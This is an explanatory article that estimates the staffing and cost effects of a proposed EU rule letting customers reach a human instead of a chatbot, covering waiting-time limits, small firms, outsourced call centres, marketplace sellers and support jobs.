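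At €6 each, the 15,000 extra conversations would cost €90,000 a month, or about €1.1 million a year. That averages 90 cents for each of the company's 100,000 monthly contacts. The €6 is also an assumption, equivalent to €45 per hour of staff time, including management and office costs. If an hour cost €20, as it might in a country with lower wages, the annual bill would be €480,000.

The cost of the software hardly affects the result. Tannenbaum reported that an AI sales agent cost 1.8% as much as staff. At that rate, an automated conversation would cost 11 cents. The figure comes from a vendor and concerns sales, but even if complaints cost five times as much to automate, staff would still account for most of the total cost.

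The number of extra staff needed depends more on what employees are allowed to decide. If 3,000 of the extra conversations each settle a problem that would otherwise have led to another conversation with staff, the company would need 14 more people instead of 17. If staff can't decide anything and 1,500 of the extra customers have to call again, it would need 19. Letting employees approve refunds up to a set amount could offset part of the cost of complying with the rule.

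The company would probably also pay more refunds, but these aren't a cost of compliance, since it owed the money anyway.

The Commission has not published a separate cost estimate for the human-contact rule. Its upper estimate of companies' running costs for all the measures together is €1.2 billion a year, and about 1,100 companies like the one in the example would be enough to reach that total. The Commission therefore presumably expects most companies to add far fewer conversations than in the example, or to comply without hiring anyone.

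### Why a waiting-time limit adds staff

Customers call more at some times than at others, but the calculation so far is based on work spread evenly over the month. Suppose the 45,000 conversations that the company's employees handle fall within 225 opening hours, an average of 200 an hour. If each conversation takes eight minutes, an employee can handle 7.5 an hour, so 27 employees on duty could keep up with the average.

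On Monday morning, 400 customers ask for a person within an hour. The number of people the company needs on duty then depends on how long the last of them may have to wait:

| Longest wait allowed | People on duty in the peak hour |
|---|---|
| About an hour | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 43 |
| 5 minutes | 50 |

A staff of 43 handles about 322 of the 400 conversations during the hour and needs another 14 minutes to clear the remaining 78. With 27 people, nearly 200 customers are still waiting when the hour ends. These figures are based on customers arriving at a steady rate and nobody hanging up. In reality, customers arrive in bursts, so a company would need a few more people to meet the same limit reliably.

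The company needs the 16 additional people for only one hour, but few employees would accept a one-hour shift. It would have to pay them for longer and find them other work, such as answering emails. California's appointment option eases this problem, because a company can move many Monday calls to Tuesday afternoon. If the EU set a 15-minute limit without an appointment option, the rule would cost companies considerably more.

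Small teams have the most trouble with bursts of calls. Three simultaneous calls cause no noticeable delay at a company with 50 people on duty, but at a shop where one person answers the telephone, the third caller waits at least 16 minutes.

### Small firms and firms without support staff

A small firm might have only modest extra work. With the same increase of 15 percentage points, a web shop with 300 contacts a month would have 45 more conversations, or about six hours of work. The owner could handle these by email in the evenings, so answering in time would be harder than managing the volume.

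Other costs don't shrink with the size of the firm. Markus compares the situation to the GDPR. Large corporations have lawyers and developers who can make changes quickly, partly with AI, while outside advice, software and legal risks take a bigger share of a small firm's margin. Suppliers could reduce the technical part of this burden. Many small shops rent their chatbot, and a supplier that adds a button for reaching staff could offer it to thousands of them at once. Each shop would still be responsible for making sure someone answers.

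Some businesses have no support staff. A single developer may sell a subscription app to 50,000 people and let software answer every message. Under Article 25, the developer would have to answer some of the messages personally or pay somebody to do so. If 1% of subscribers needed a person each month, that would mean 500 conversations and about 67 hours of work, the equivalent of a part-time job. An app that earns 20 cents a month per subscriber, or €10,000 in total, could pay for this, though it would take a noticeable part of those earnings.

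Dropshippers would find it harder to offer useful human support. Freshfields describes them as sellers who never handle the goods and pass each order to a third party, often outside the EU, which ships the product and may also deal with returns. A seller could easily have a person answer emails, but unless the contract with the supplier gives that person access to delivery data and a way to authorise returns, they could only tell the customer to wait for someone else.

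### Outsourced call centres and marketplace sellers

Markus's summary does not require the company to employ the person directly, so a call centre could probably provide the human contact. The company would remain responsible for the result and would need to change its contract with the call centre. Paying per call rewards short conversations, so the contract should also require the call centre to track how many customers come back with the same problem. It should let agents issue refunds up to a set limit and require that a person answer. Without that last requirement, the call centre could save money by using its own voice bot, and customers would still not reach a person.

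Sharing a call centre with other companies can make it cheaper to staff for busy periods. If a heating firm is busy in January and a travel agency in July, the same people can serve both, as long as they know both businesses. The saving is lost if all the clients are busy at the same time, such as retailers before Christmas.

Sellers on marketplaces don't fully control how customers reach them. Under Article 25, each seller would need its own route to a person, in addition to the one the marketplace owes its users. If the marketplace put a chatbot in front of the seller's inbox, the seller might be unable to remove it. A careful seller would show its telephone number and email address wherever the marketplace allows, and check regularly that messages arrive. If the marketplace also handles customer service for the seller, their agreement should specify who can approve a refund. A sentence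 in Article 25 on who is responsible when customers can't reach a person would help both.

### What the rule could mean for support jobs

In the example, the rule would add 17 jobs to a team of 34. But companies are automating support anyway, so the rule might only slow the loss of support jobs. Suppose better software would cut the share of contacts reaching staff from 30% today to 15% in 2029, but the rule kept it at 25%. The company would then employ 28 people, compared with 17 without the rule and 34 today.

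The available evidence is about automation, not a right to reach a person. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that raised productivity by 15%. If the company gave its whole team an assistant with the same effect, it could handle 45,000 conversations with 44 people instead of 50, which would offset about a third of the hiring. Klarna kept its chatbot when it recruited more people, so a company can offer customers a person without returning to its old staffing levels.

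The jobs could be outside the EU. As Markus describes it, Article 25 doesn't specify where the person must work, so a French company could meet the duty with a call centre in Morocco. A language requirement would keep some of the work in Europe, particularly for languages such as Finnish or Latvian that few people speak elsewhere, but live translation could reduce that effect.

Support employees' work would probably get harder. If software handles the simple requests, employees spend their days on disputed bills and customers who have already lost patience. A company that plans for eight minutes per conversation, its average before the chatbot, may find that the conversations left for its staff take 12. It would then need 75 people instead of 50 to handle its 45,000 conversations.
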